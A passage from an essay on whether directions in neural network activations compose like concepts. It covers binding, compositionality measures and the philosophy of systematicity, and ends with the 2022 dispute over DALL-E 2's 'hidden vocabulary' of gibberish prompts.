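A more basic problem with addition is that it loses word order. Let "birds" be $(1,0,0)$, "eat" be $(0,1,0)$ and "bugs" be $(0,0,1)$. The sum is $(1,1,1)$ for both "birds eat bugs" and "bugs eat birds". Longer vectors wouldn't help, because the order of the terms never affects a sum. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) make the same point in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* with a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck.

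To keep such cases apart, a network has to mark which part fills which role, which researchers call binding. Adding a vector for each role isn't enough, since birds + eater + bugs + eaten is again the same sum for both sentences. The second difference makes the requirement precise. Let $c(f, r)$ be the code for filler $f$ in role $r$, and suppose that the network represents a sentence by adding these codes. The vector for "birds eat bugs" minus the vector for "bugs eat birds" is

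$$c(\text{birds}, \text{eater}) + c(\text{bugs}, \text{eaten}) - c(\text{bugs}, \text{eater}) - c(\text{birds}, \text{eaten})$$

This is the interaction between filler and role. If it is zero, the two sentences have the same vector. So a network of this kind can represent who eats whom only if fillers and roles interact, and a test that treated every interaction as a failure of composition would fail the network for an interaction it needs.

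Paul Smolensky's tensor products, proposed in 1990, create this interaction by multiplying. To bind a filler $f$ to a role $r$, one takes their outer product $fr^T$, a grid whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $f_i r_j$. Then one adds the grids for all the pairs. Let birds be $(1,0)$, bugs $(0,1)$, eater $(1,0)$ and eaten $(0,1)$. The two sentences (leaving out the verb, which they share) become

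$$\text{birds eat bugs} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{bugs eat birds} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the grid by the eater vector shows who is eating. The first grid gives $(1,0)$, which is birds, and the second gives $(0,1)$, which is bugs.

The answer is exact because the role vectors are at right angles. If eaten were $(0.6, 0.8)$ instead, the same question about "birds eat bugs" would return $(1, 0.6)$, which is birds with a substantial amount of bugs mixed in. Multiplying by $(1, -0.75)$, which is at right angles to the new eaten vector, would still give the exact answer. Here too, the best direction for reading something differs from the direction used to write it.

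A tensor product that binds a filler with 4,096 entries to a role with 4,096 entries is a grid of nearly 17 million entries. Later schemes compress the grid back to the original size, which introduces some error. It isn't clear whether trained networks do anything similar. Wattenberg and Viégas cite one study of CLIP with largely negative results and another that found some signs of tensor-like structure in recurrent networks, an older design.

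They find another mechanism more natural for transformers. A network can represent the ordered pair $(x, y)$ as

$$r = Ax + By$$

where $A$ and $B$ are two different fixed matrices. If both are random rotations, "birds as eater" and "birds as eaten" point in nearly unrelated directions, and a linear readout can recover each. An attention layer already does something close to this when it takes information from another token position, multiplies it by a matrix and adds the result to the residual stream.

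This would complicate the search for codes. With $m$ concepts and two roles, a sparse autoencoder would probably find $2m$ directions, two for each concept, and nothing would indicate which ones belong together. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates echo features. They suggest that echo features could also explain why the best direction for predicting a behaviour is sometimes a poor one for changing it. For example, a layer might add a transformed copy of the previous token's vector to each token's vector. A probe for toxic text might pick up the transformed copy, while the next word depends mostly on the toxicity of the current token. Subtracting the probe's direction would then have little effect. Wattenberg and Viégas describe all this as conjecture, though they cite several reports of such mismatches between predicting a behaviour and changing it.

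Tensor products would make the duplication worse, since $m$ concepts could produce $m^2$ bound pairs. A sparse autoencoder might learn "inspiring" and "architecture" but have too few examples of inspiring architecture to learn the pair.

Some bindings may not correspond to any fixed direction. Feng and Steinhardt found evidence that language models tag tokens with something like a shared ID, so that two tokens belong together if a certain part of their vectors nearly matches. The IDs could be effectively random from one passage to the next. A researcher looking for a direction that means "eater" would then not find one, even though the model represents who eats whom.

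### Any meanings can be made to compose

So addition is too narrow a rule. But allowing every possible rule makes the principle of compositionality empty. Zadrozny, in *From compositional to systematic semantics* (1994), proved that for any assignment of meanings $m$ there is a compositional assignment $\mu$ that encodes it:

$$\mu(s.t) = \mu(s)(\mu(t)), \qquad \mu(s)(s) = m(s)$$

Here $s.t$ is the expression made by joining $s$ and $t$. The new meaning of each expression is a function. Applying the function for $s$ to the function for $t$ gives the new meaning of $s.t$, and applying the function for $s$ to $s$ itself recovers the original meaning of $s$.

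Zadrozny illustrates the trick with "high seas", which means the open sea and has little to do with height. The new meaning of "high" is a list that matches "wall" with a wall that is high and "seas" with the open sea. The meaning of "high seas" is then a function of the meanings of "high" and "seas", as the principle requires, because a function can be defined case by case. In effect, the new word meanings contain a lookup table. Theo Janssen had already shown in 1983 that changing the rules of grammar, instead of the meanings, can have the same result.

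Several critics objected that Zadrozny's new meanings aren't really meanings. An example about numerals from the same paper helps illustrate the issue. If one builds a numeral by adding digits on the right, its value is $10N + D$, where $N$ is the value so far and $D$ is the new digit. So 105 is $10 \times 10 + 5$. Zadrozny proves that if one adds digits on the left instead, no polynomial in the values of the two parts gives the value of the whole. No other function of those values does either, because "5" and "05" both stand for five, but putting a 1 in front gives 15 in one case and 105 in the other.

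Zadrozny's theorem still supplies a compositional assignment for these numerals, but only by giving "5" and "05" different meanings. Dag Westerståhl objected that the construction doesn't preserve the language's synonyms, and Janssen found it strange for synonymous sentences to get different meanings. Kazmi and Pelletier added that letting every expression mean itself is also compositional, but obviously isn't a theory of meaning.

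Lappin and Zadrozny, in *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning* (2000), reply that any compositional assignment has to give different meanings to expressions that aren't interchangeable. They prove that a version of the construction lets expressions that are interchangeable everywhere keep a shared meaning, whereas letting every expression mean itself gives them different meanings. They conclude that the critics want meanings to match some prior sense of synonymy, which the usual definition doesn't require.

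The critics' requirement seems reasonable for a language, because its speakers have views about which expressions mean the same thing. It rules out little in a neural network, where two different inputs almost never produce exactly the same vector. When no two inputs share a vector, a rule defined case by case can always turn the vectors for the parts into the vector for the whole. Researchers have a similar freedom when they use very flexible maps to match a network's activations to the steps of an algorithm.

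Zadrozny's own remedy is to restrict the rule in advance. Suppose the value of a numeral must be $aN + bD + c$, where $D$ is the digit added, $N$ is the value of the rest, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants. The values of "00", "01" and "10" determine the constants, and every other numeral is then a test. If digits are added on the right, the rule is $10N + D$, which is correct for every numeral. If they are added on the left, the rule is $10D + N$, which is correct for two-digit numerals but gives 15 for 105.

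### Measures that limit the rule

Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, applies this kind of limit to vectors. The researcher first specifies the parts of each input, such as "red" and "square", and chooses a rule for combining vectors and a measure of distance. A program then searches for the part vectors that, when combined by the rule, come closest to the model's actual vectors. The average distance that remains is the tree reconstruction error:

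$$\mathrm{TRE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta\big(f(x_i),\, \hat f(d_i)\big)$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the model's vector for input $x_i$, $\hat f(d_i)$ is the vector built from its parts $d_i$, and $\delta$ is the distance. An error of zero means the chosen rule reproduces every vector exactly.

The measure has a simple relation to the second difference. Suppose a model's vectors each have a single entry, equal to 0 for blue squares, 2 for red squares, 3 for blue circles and 9 for red circles. The second difference, or interaction, is 4. If the rule is addition, one best fit assigns 0 to blue, 4 to red, −1 to square and 4 to circle. It predicts −1, 3, 4 and 8, so each prediction is off by 1, a quarter of the interaction.

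Andreas also proves a version of the triviality result. If every input has its own distinct description in terms of parts, some rule always gives zero error, so the researcher has to restrict the rule, and how much to restrict it is a matter of judgement. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) takes the vectors that a language model gives for the two parts of a phrase and finds the best rule within a chosen set of functions. Even linear rules of the form $Ax + By$ can be very flexible. With 4,096-entry vectors, such a rule can fit up to 8,192 phrases exactly as long as their combined part vectors are linearly independent, which is likely if few words recur. A low error on the phrases used for fitting would then mean very little, so the rule needs testing on held-out combinations.

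Andreas tested the measure on ordinary phrases, using vectors for words and two-word phrases trained on 250 million words of news text, with addition as the rule for combining word vectors. People tended to rate phrases with lower error as more compositional, though the correlation was modest (−0.34). "Application form" and "polo shirt" had some of the lowest errors, and "lip service" and "nest egg" had some of the highest.

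A code that contains almost no information can also have a low error. Andreas trained 100 pairs of networks to play a game in which a speaker describes two objects with a string of characters and a listener has to reconstruct them. A third of the possible object pairs never appeared in training. Speakers with lower error had a smaller gap between their training and test scores, but also lower scores overall, largely because some used trivial strategies, such as sending the same message whatever they saw. Such a message is perfectly predictable from its parts, since every part can contribute the same thing. Some pairs also did well without a low error. One language with an error of 4.30 had a test score of 0.61, while another with an error of 2.96 had a test score of 0.59.

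*Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) addresses part of this problem by dividing the error by the error for randomly assigned attributes. Some sets of vectors are easy to decompose into any parts, so the ratio shows whether the researcher's chosen parts fit better than arbitrary ones.

Another approach is to allow any rule but count its length. Zadrozny, in *Minimum Description Length and Compositionality*, had suggested defining compositional semantics as the simplest semantics that obeys the principle. Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, develop a similar idea for activations. They use Kolmogorov complexity, $K(Z)$, the length of the shortest program that outputs $Z$. Let $Z$ be a collection of activation vectors. They assume that the shortest program describes each vector by a "sentence" of discrete symbols,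 then turns the sentences into vectors with a function $f$ and corrects any errors. With $W$ for the sentences and $p_w$ for the probabilities of different sentences, the compositionality of $Z$ is

$$C(Z) = \frac{K(Z)}{K(Z \mid W)} = \frac{K(p_w) + K(W \mid p_w) + K(f) + K(Z \mid W, f)}{K(f) + K(Z \mid W, f)}$$

The score is high if the vectors as a whole take a long program to describe, but a short one once the sentences are known.

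For example, suppose a million vectors each represent one of 100 objects in one of 100 styles, with all pairs equally likely. Specifying the pair takes about 13.3 bits per vector, or 13.3 million bits in total. If $f$ is a table with 10,000 entries of 1,000 bits each, it takes 10 million bits, and the score is about $23.3 / 10 = 2.3$. If $f$ instead stores 500 bits for each object and each style and joins the two pieces, it takes 100,000 bits, and the score is about $13.4 / 0.1 = 134$. These scores ignore errors and the bits needed to describe $p_w$. They also rise with the number of vectors, so they are comparable only between collections of similar size.

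This definition also gives a low score to a speaker that always sends the same message. A constant $Z$ has almost no complexity, so the numerator is small.

The main drawback is that nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Elmoznino and colleagues estimate a version of the score for cases where the sentences are given. For networks that had learned to communicate in the usual way, the score was 1, the lowest possible, meaning that the sentences mapped to objects arbitrarily. Networks that were repeatedly reset, each time learning from the previous generation's messages, scored higher. English, French, Spanish, German and Japanese scored about the same, assuming all five are equally expressive. For activations that come without sentences, Elmoznino and colleagues only sketch a method, and they warn that its results might be sensitive to the choice of network, the training settings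 and the amount of data.

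## The argument from composition to representation

A code can compose well without representing anything. In Andreas's communication game, a speaker that always sent the same message could still have a low error. So even if a code composes, it takes a further argument to show that it represents birds. Philosophers developed versions of that argument for human and animal minds decades before anyone looked for directions in language models, and the best-known version was an attack on neural networks.

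### Phrase books and grammars

Connectionism is the view that networks of simple, connected units are a good model of how the mind works. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argue that connectionism can't explain systematicity. In their example, someone who learned English by memorising an enormous phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because one can learn any entry in a phrase book without learning the rest. But any native speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn think the same goes for thoughts, and that nobody's mind is limited to seventy-four unrelated thoughts.

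Their explanation is that the thought that John loves the girl has the same parts as the thought that the girl loves John, in a different arrangement. This explanation works only if each part makes "approximately the same semantic contribution" wherever it occurs. Otherwise "brown" might mean brown before a noun and dead after "is", and "this is a brown cow" wouldn't imply "this cow is brown".

Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that vocabulary is like a phrase book, since someone can know the word "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer". So the basic codes can be independent of one another, and systematicity should appear only in their combinations.

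An older argument that thoughts have parts started from productivity, and critics could resist it by denying that human abilities are unlimited. David Rumelhart and James McClelland pointed out that people struggle with sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn attribute this to limited memory and attention, but they don't need to settle the dispute to argue from systematicity, which already shows up in very short sentences.

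### What networks leave open

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument allows that a neural network can be systematic. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* explains, one can build a network that can represent both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", but one can just as well build a network that can represent only one of them. Even if minds are networks, that alone doesn't explain why all the minds we find are systematic, which Fodor and Pylyshyn regard as a psychological law. Connectionists could explain it by giving their networks states with reusable parts, but Fodor and Pylyshyn respond that such networks would merely implement the older theory, in which minds process symbols.

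That complaint has little force against interpretability research, since a researcher would be glad to find that a language model implements a system of reusable parts. But the observation behind it is useful, because the test is informative only if a network could be either systematic or unsystematic. If every network had to be systematic, success with a new combination would not be evidence about any particular code.

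Some critics denied that thought is as systematic as Fodor and Pylyshyn claim. Braddon-Mitchell and Fitzpatrick gave an evolutionary explanation of systematicity that doesn't rely on structured representations. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) objected that Fodor and Pylyshyn assume connectionists avoid structured representations, when many had tried to build them into networks.

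Smolensky, van Gelder and Chalmers argue that a representation can have structure without literally containing its parts. Fodor and McLaughlin define a classical constituent as one that occurs whenever the whole occurs, as the word "John" does in "John loves Mary". With Smolensky's tensor products, the vector for "John" isn't a piece of the vector for the sentence, but a suitable operation can extract it. Fodor and McLaughlin grant that this is structure "in an extended sense" but doubt that it can explain systematic inference. Chalmers replies that a network can compute with such structure directly, as do Niklasson and van Gelder. Aydede agrees that the structure is genuine but questions whether a network that uses it is an alternative to the classical theory.

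A test of codes shouldn't require the code for a part to appear unchanged in the activation for the whole, because later layers may still be able to recover the part and use it. The test doesn't have to settle whether such a network counts as classical.

### The Generality Constraint

In 1982, Evans proposed a similar principle, the Generality Constraint, under which someone who can think that *a* is *F* and that *b* is *G* must also be able to think that *a* is *G* and that *b* is *F*. For example, anyone who can think that the cat is hungry and that the dog is asleep can also think that the cat is asleep. Evans treats the constraint as a condition that any account of thought has to meet, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn treat systematicity as an observed fact that needs explaining.

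In *Varieties of the generality constraint*, Clapp and Duhau argue that the generality constraint is a template, which makes a definite claim only once we specify what counts as being able to think something, what thinking it involves, and which recombinations are relevant. Evans himself excluded category mistakes, such as "Caesar is prime", and conceded that our actual thoughts may only approximate the ideal. Demanding more on all three points makes the constraint more significant but less plausible. For example, if thinking something requires knowing what would make it true, even normal adults fail the constraint, because most people roughly know what would make "Obama passed the health care bill" true, but few know what would make "The health care bill passed Obama" true.

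A test of systematicity that demands too little will pass even a phrase book. Clapp and Duhau read Fodor and Pylyshyn as saying that a mind is systematic if it accepts every grammatical rearrangement of any sentence it accepts. They imagine a creature whose mental sentences have no parts, and which trivially meets this standard because its sentences can't be rearranged. This is a rather harsh reading of Fodor and Pylyshyn, whose examples specify the related thought (that the girl loves John) without relying on the thinker's own mental grammar. But research on codes could run into the same problem. Any code will pass if researchers count only the combinations a model handles as "well-formed".

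### Bees and brood chambers

Peter Carruthers argues that the strict constraint would deny concepts to most or all other animals. A bee may be able to think that there is nectar 200 metres north of the hive, and that the brood chamber is above it, but not that there is nectar 200 metres north of the brood chamber. Bees navigate by the sun outside the hive and by gravity and smell in the dark inside it, and they may have no way to combine the two kinds of spatial information.

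In *Invertebrate Minds*, Carruthers says that humans meet the strict constraint because we can suppose anything at all, as when a child supposes that a banana is a telephone. He thinks this ability evolved late, in creatures that already had beliefs and made plans, so it can't be what makes a state a thought. He proposes that a creature with a thought of the form "*a* is *F*" need only be able to combine *F* with some other subjects and *a* with some other properties. Without that much flexibility, he says, there would be no good reason to believe that the thought has parts.

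Two of Carruthers's examples show the evidence he has in mind. Researchers trained one group of bees to feed from a boat in the middle of a lake and another at an equally distant spot on the shore. Both groups danced in the hive to advertise their food. Many other bees flew to the shore, but none flew out across the lake. More of them flew to the boat as the researchers moved it closer to the far shore, so they weren't just avoiding water. Carruthers takes seriously the suggestion that bees combine the location given by the dance with a mental map. The Australian digger wasp, by contrast, builds an elaborate tower to protect its eggs but can't make a minor repair or adjust when an experimenter buries the tower in sand. Each stage of building responds to what the wasp perceives, but the stages don't combine in new ways.

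Philosophers disagree about whether honeybees satisfy the generality constraint. Carruthers (2012) argues in *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)* that the well-motivated versions of the constraint support the view that invertebrates have concepts. Aguilera Dreyse (2011) argues in *Do honeybees have concepts?* that honeybees don't satisfy it. Elisabeth Camp also requires only that a thinker can entertain many of the possible recombinations, but *Putting Thoughts to Work* (Camp 2009) adds that the thinker must be able to do so when nothing in front of them prompts the thought, a condition called stimulus-independence.

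Clapp and Duhau think the brood-chamber example isn't even a failure. If bees have one system of representation for outside the hive and another for inside, a mixture of the two isn't well-formed in either, so no version of the constraint requires bees to think it. The same might apply to two steering vectors from distant layers of a language model. If the layers use different codes, the sum of the vectors may not be well-formed at either layer, and its failure wouldn't be evidence against either vector.

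### Ruling out a theory of concepts

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore used composition to reject the prototype theory of concepts. According to this theory, a concept represents the features typical of a category, so the concept of a bird involves flying and having feathers, even though some birds can't fly. In *The red herring and the pet fish* (1996), Fodor and Lepore argue that concepts must be compositional because they are productive, but that prototypes aren't compositional, as "pet fish" is supposed to show. They conclude that concepts aren't prototypes, and regard it as nearly certain that "the structure of concepts is not statistical".

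The psychologist James Hampton, who defends prototype theory, notes in *Compositionality and Concepts* (2017) that Fodor and Lepore often return to this "knock-down" argument. In *Typicality and Compositionality*, Hampton and Jönsson accept that combinations of prototypes are rarely strictly compositional, but reject the argument's conclusion. They propose that a complex concept's parts, the way they combine, and general knowledge together determine its content.

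The dispute matters for steering vectors because the average activation over many examples of a concept resembles a prototype. If Fodor and Lepore are right, such an average could fail to compose even in a model that has the concept, because the average wouldn't be the concept. If Hampton and Jönsson are right, the concept itself could fail the strict test.

### The argument for codes in a network

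These sources suggest the following argument about codes:

1. If a code stands for a concept, the model uses it in the same way across contexts.
2. So researchers can predict the code's effect in a new combination from the parts.
3. A stored association gives no such prediction.
4. So success with new combinations is evidence that the code is a representation, and failure is evidence that it isn't.

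One problem is that the argument begins with concepts and ends with representations, but a state such as the bend of a thermostat's metal strip can represent something without combining with anything. Shea (2022), in *Concepts as plug & play devices*, reserves the word "concept" for recombinable components of deliberate thought, and contrasts these with special-purpose representations such as place cells. Each place cell in a rodent's brain is active when the animal is at a particular location. Cells for neighbouring locations become wired together, and the animal can use these connections to compare routes before setting off. Place cells represent location, but nobody expects one to combine with an arbitrary property the way "Paris" does.

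*The Generality Constraint and the Structure of Thought* (Beck, 2012) makes a similar argument about analogue magnitude states, which represent quantities approximately. Beck argues from experimental evidence that these states don't recombine as the Generality Constraint requires. He concludes that their content isn't conceptual, but not that they have no content. A code's failure to combine is therefore evidence mainly against the claim that the model has the concept.

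### The same use in every context

Even for concepts, some connectionists deny that the code stays the same. Smolensky suggested finding a network's representation of coffee by subtracting its representation of "can without coffee" from that of "can with coffee". Researchers now use essentially the same subtraction to make steering vectors. Smolensky expected that using a tree or a man instead of a can would give different results, with only a family resemblance to one another.

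Fodor and Pylyshyn reply with an inference. Turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. The conclusion is guaranteed only if "slower than" means the same thing in each sentence, not merely something similar. It isn't enough for each relation to be transitive. "Furrier than" is also transitive, but if turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are furrier than Ferraris, it doesn't follow that turtles are slower than Ferraris.

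The reply shows that reliable inference needs something to stay constant, but not that the subtraction isolates it. The difference between a can with coffee and a can without it may also reflect that the coffee is in a container, while the difference for a tree may reflect that coffee in a tree is strange. So the difference vectors could vary a lot even if the model has a single code for coffee that it uses every time. The model could also have no such code and still get most inferences right, since a trained network doesn't have to guarantee that its inferences are valid.

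Roles add another complication, because if a network marks them with different matrices, a researcher who has found only the direction for birds as eaters would see it fail whenever something eats the birds. Fodor and Pylyshyn criticise an early version of this scheme, in which "John as agent" and "John as patient" are separate primitive features. These features are no more related to each other than either is to "has a handle", so there is no reason why a system with one should have the other. The matrices would supply the missing relation, but the researcher has to find them before recognising the two directions for birds as one concept.

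So the premise is plausible only for a specified range of contexts. Carruthers's version of the constraint, which requires some recombinations rather than all of them, fits codes better than Evans's.

### From constant use to prediction

A component can make the same contribution in every context and still have different effects. Fodor and Pylyshyn give the example of "good". A good book is good to read, a good rest leaves one refreshed, and a good fight is fun to watch or to be in. They argue that "good" means the same thing in each case, roughly that something satisfies the relevant interest in things of its kind. One can therefore know, in a sense, what "a good flurg" means without knowing what flurgs are, though one couldn't predict what a good flurg is like. Similarly, a direction for "good" in a language model might raise the probability of "gripping" for books and of "refreshing" for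 naps. A researcher who expected it to raise the probability of the same words everywhere would wrongly conclude that it doesn't compose.

Hampton and Jönsson suggest that predicting the effect of a combination requires the parts, the rule for combining them and often some general knowledge. A language model has a great deal of general knowledge, which its later layers can apply before any output appears. Predictions are therefore more reliable for activations near the point where the codes combine than for the output, but success there is weaker evidence about how the model uses the codes.

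A failed prediction could mean that the code doesn't represent the concept, that the researcher assumed the wrong rule, or that too many codes were active at once and interfered with one another. Fodor and Pylyshyn faced a similar problem when they blamed limited memory for people's trouble with complicated sentences. Their evidence was that people do better with more time, more motivation, or a pencil and paper. Researchers could run a similar test on a network. If a failed combination works when fewer other concepts are present, or at a lower steering strength, interference is a good explanation. Without such a test, researchers could blame any failure on interference.

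### What a stored association predicts

The third premise is true of a phrase book or any other pure table, but those are the easiest alternatives to rule out. Fuzzy tables and shortcuts such as word matching also make predictions about new combinations, and some of those predictions agree with a representation's. The network's architecture can also make codes combine by addition whether or not they stand for anything.

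Braddon-Mitchell and Fitzpatrick's reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn suggests another rival explanation. If evolution could favour creatures with systematic abilities even though their representations have no parts, training could produce networks like that too. Text about who loves whom usually goes in both directions, so a model might learn "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" separately because both are useful. Its success with the second sentence would then be due to the training data, which is another reason to test invented combinations.

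A stored association is therefore less likely than a representation to give the right prediction. How much less likely depends on the combination and on which associations the network could plausibly have stored.

### Necessary, sufficient or evidence

People who rely on composition mean different things by it. *Concepts and the Modularity of Thought* (2010) treats composition as necessary for having concepts. It argues that minds made entirely of specialised modules can't have concepts, because concepts must be freely recombinable, and it applies this argument to Carruthers's modular theory of the mind. Fodor and Lepore's objection to prototypes also depends on composition being necessary. If it is, one clear failure to compose refutes the claim that a code is a concept. Quilty-Dunn disagrees, holding that concepts are representations of a certain sort and that having them requires no particular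 mental ability.

Free recombination is a demanding requirement for a code, and human thought may not fully meet it. *The generality of particular thought* (2010) objects to two arguments for Evans's strong constraint and defends a weaker version, which covers only a reasonable range of recombinations. Under the weaker version, a single failure to recombine may fall outside that range and so not violate the constraint.

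Fodor and Pylyshyn come closest to treating composition as sufficient for representation, since they think only representations with parts can explain systematicity. But they are explaining a law that covers every thought a person can have, and a researcher who tests a code in 20 combinations has only 20 results. Block's lookup-table machine would get all 20 right. Even if the results do show that the network's representations have parts, the code being tested might track something that only correlates with the concept it is named after. For example, a direction labelled "French" could combine perfectly with formality, recipes and sarcasm but represent accented letters.

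Composition can still be evidence, which is its only role in the fourth step of the argument. Carruthers also uses it as evidence that a creature's thoughts have parts.

### Working out the odds

Bayes' theorem gives the strength of this evidence. Let $R$ be the hypothesis that a code is a representation and $A$ the hypothesis that it is an artifact, such as a stored association. Assuming that these are the only options,

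$$\frac{P(R \mid \text{pass})}{P(A \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(R)}{P(A)} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid R)}{P(\text{pass} \mid A)}$$

A pass multiplies the odds by the last fraction. Composition is necessary if $P(\text{pass} \mid R) = 1$, since a failure then rules out $R$. It is sufficient if $P(\text{pass} \mid A) = 0$, since a pass then rules out $A$. For composition to be evidence, $P(\text{pass} \mid R)$ only has to be larger than $P(\text{pass} \mid A)$.

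Suppose, using invented pass rates, that representations pass the test 80% of the time and artifacts 20%. A pass multiplies the odds that a code is a representation by $0.8/0.2 = 4$, and a failure multiplies them by $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$. If the code is equally likely to be either before the test, a pass raises the probability that it is a representation from 50% to 80%, and a failure lowers it to 20%.

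Now suppose that artifacts pass 70% of the time, perhaps because the combinations are easy or because the network combines most things additively. A pass then multiplies the odds by $0.8/0.7 \approx 1.1$, which raises a probability of 50% to about 53%. A failure multiplies them by $0.2/0.3 \approx 0.67$, which lowers it from 50% to 40%. So when artifacts can pass a test easily, failures are more informative than passes, although reports of compositional codes usually emphasise the passes.

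Uncertainty about the rule for combining codes weakens the evidence from a failed test more than the evidence from a passed one. Suppose that a representation passes 95% of the time if the researcher has the right rule and 20% of the time otherwise. If the researcher is right about the rule in 80% of cases, representations pass $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 80\%$ of the time, as before. If the researcher is right in only 40% of cases, they pass 50% of the time. If artifacts still pass 20% of the time, a success then multiplies the odds that the code is a representation by 2.5 instead of 4, and a failure multiplies them by about 0.63 instead of 0.25.

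How likely a passing code is to be a representation also depends on how common representations are among the codes tested. They might be rare, because the methods for finding codes always return something. Suppose a researcher tests 100 codes, of which only 10 are representations, using a fairly good test that passes 80% of representations and 20% of artifacts. About 8 representations and 18 artifacts will pass, so fewer than a third of the passing codes will be representations.

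More tests help only if an artifact that passes one test won't pass the rest for the same reason. If each artifact has an independent 20% chance of passing on each combination, and each representation an independent 80% chance, ten passes in a row multiply the odds that the code is a representation by $4^{10}$, or about a million. But the same rates could arise if one in five artifacts and four in five representations passed every time and the rest never did. Ten passes would then multiply the odds by 4, the same as one pass.

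## Gibberish words, optimised prompts and trained tokens

In 2022, two researchers made a well-known attempt to show that codes stand for concepts by combining them. They gave an image generator two pieces of gibberish with the word "eating" between them and got pictures of birds eating bugs. They didn't compare these with its pictures for the same request in English, or for gibberish with no apparent meaning. Later experiments on made-up words, optimised prompts and trained tokens include some of these comparisons.

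### The hidden vocabulary of DALL-E 2

OpenAI's DALL-E 2 generated images from a written caption, using a vector that CLIP's text encoder computed from the caption. It was bad at spelling, so a request for an image of the word "airplane" often produced a picture of gibberish text. Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, reported that entering this gibberish as a new prompt frequently produced images of airplanes.

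They could use the model only through OpenAI's interface, so they worked by trial and error. They asked for a scene with writing in it, transcribed the writing and typed it back in. The caption "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles" gave a picture whose text included "Vicootes" and "Apoploe vesrreaitais". As prompts, "Vicootes" produced pictures of vegetables and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced pictures of birds. When they repeated the experiment with the farmers, they got "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", which seemed to mean bugs or pests. A caption about two whales discussing food gave "Wa ch zod ahaakes rea", which produced pictures of seafood.

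They then combined the gibberish words in one prompt, "Apoploe vesrreaitais eating Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", and some of the images showed birds eating bugs. When they asked for "Apoploe vesrreaitais" in different artistic styles, the images still showed something that flies, but sometimes it was an insect instead of a bird.

Daras and Dimakis were fairly open about the limits of these results. The string for bugs produced bugs or pests in only about half the images, and mostly other animals in the rest. Much of the gibberish produced random images when they used it as a prompt, and they had to experiment a lot to find other robust strings.

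The combined prompt's failures are weaker evidence against compositionality than they seem. If the string for birds always worked and the string for bugs worked half the time, a model that combined them perfectly would still draw birds eating bugs in only half the images. Daras and Dimakis don't report how often the combined prompt worked, so it's impossible to tell whether it did worse than its parts.

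But the successes are also weak evidence. Birds often eat bugs, so a picture of a bird eating something may well include a bug whatever the second string is. Two tests would help, but Daras and Dimakis report neither. One is to replace the second string with new gibberish and count how often bugs still appear. The other is to swap the two strings. A model that merely mixed birds, bugs and eating would probably still draw birds eating bugs, whereas a model that used the strings as nouns should at least sometimes draw bugs eating birds.

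The style tests raise a different problem. If "Apoploe vesrreaitais" sometimes gives flying insects, it may stand for flying animals in general, in which case only the label "birds" is wrong, not the code. Or what it stands for may change with the words around it, which would be evidence against it making the same contribution everywhere. A few pictures in each style aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

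### The case against a secret language

Benjamin Hilton, a researcher who also had access to DALL-E 2, replied on Twitter that the model had no secret language, or at least none that anyone had found yet. Hilton's best guess was that the results were due to chance.

A gibberish string can consistently produce pictures of one thing by chance, even if the string has no meaning. Aaron Snoswell pointed out in The Conversation in 2022 that DALL-E 2 had no way to indicate that it had failed to interpret a prompt, so it drew something for any input. Pictures from the same string also tend to resemble each other, because the same text encoder processes the string each time.

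The link between the gibberish and the caption that produced it is better evidence, but the standard for a match was loose. The farmers' caption mentioned neither birds nor bugs, but Daras and Dimakis suggested that the farmers might be talking about birds that interfere with their vegetables. If one gibberish string in ten produced something that a reader could connect with the caption by chance, a researcher who tried 40 strings would find about four matches and could report only those. Snoswell similarly pointed out that the images people shared online had been picked from a larger number.

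Besides chance, the way CLIP splits text into tokens could explain what looks like a hidden vocabulary. CLIP uses byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging letter sequences that often occur together. Common words usually end up as single tokens, while rare words and gibberish break into several. Millière (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, noticed that "Apoploe" contains the opening tokens of Apodidae and Ploceidae, the Latin names of two bird families. The model could have learned to associate those tokens with birds from captions that used the Latin names.

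This explanation resembles the case of the fuzzy table, which translates "kitty" correctly because the word shares letter pairs with "kitten". The string would carry information about birds only because of how bird names are spelled. Daras and Dimakis conjecture that CLIP's vector for the string lies close to its vector for "bird". If so, the shared tokens could be the reason.

Snoswell thought neither tokens nor "garbage in, garbage out" explained everything. For example, removing single characters from the gibberish seemed to corrupt the images in very specific ways. This could still be an effect of tokens, because deleting one letter can change how the tokeniser splits the rest of the word. Snoswell also observed that gibberish words didn't necessarily combine into coherent pictures, as they should if they belonged to a real language.

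### How well English combined

Whether this last observation counts against the gibberish depends on how well DALL-E 2 combined ordinary words. Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022), in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, gave the model 14 deliberately difficult English captions and looked at ten images for each. Five captions produced at least one fully correct image, but none produced ten. When they asked for a flowery red basketball in front of a similar blue one, only one of the ten images was correct.

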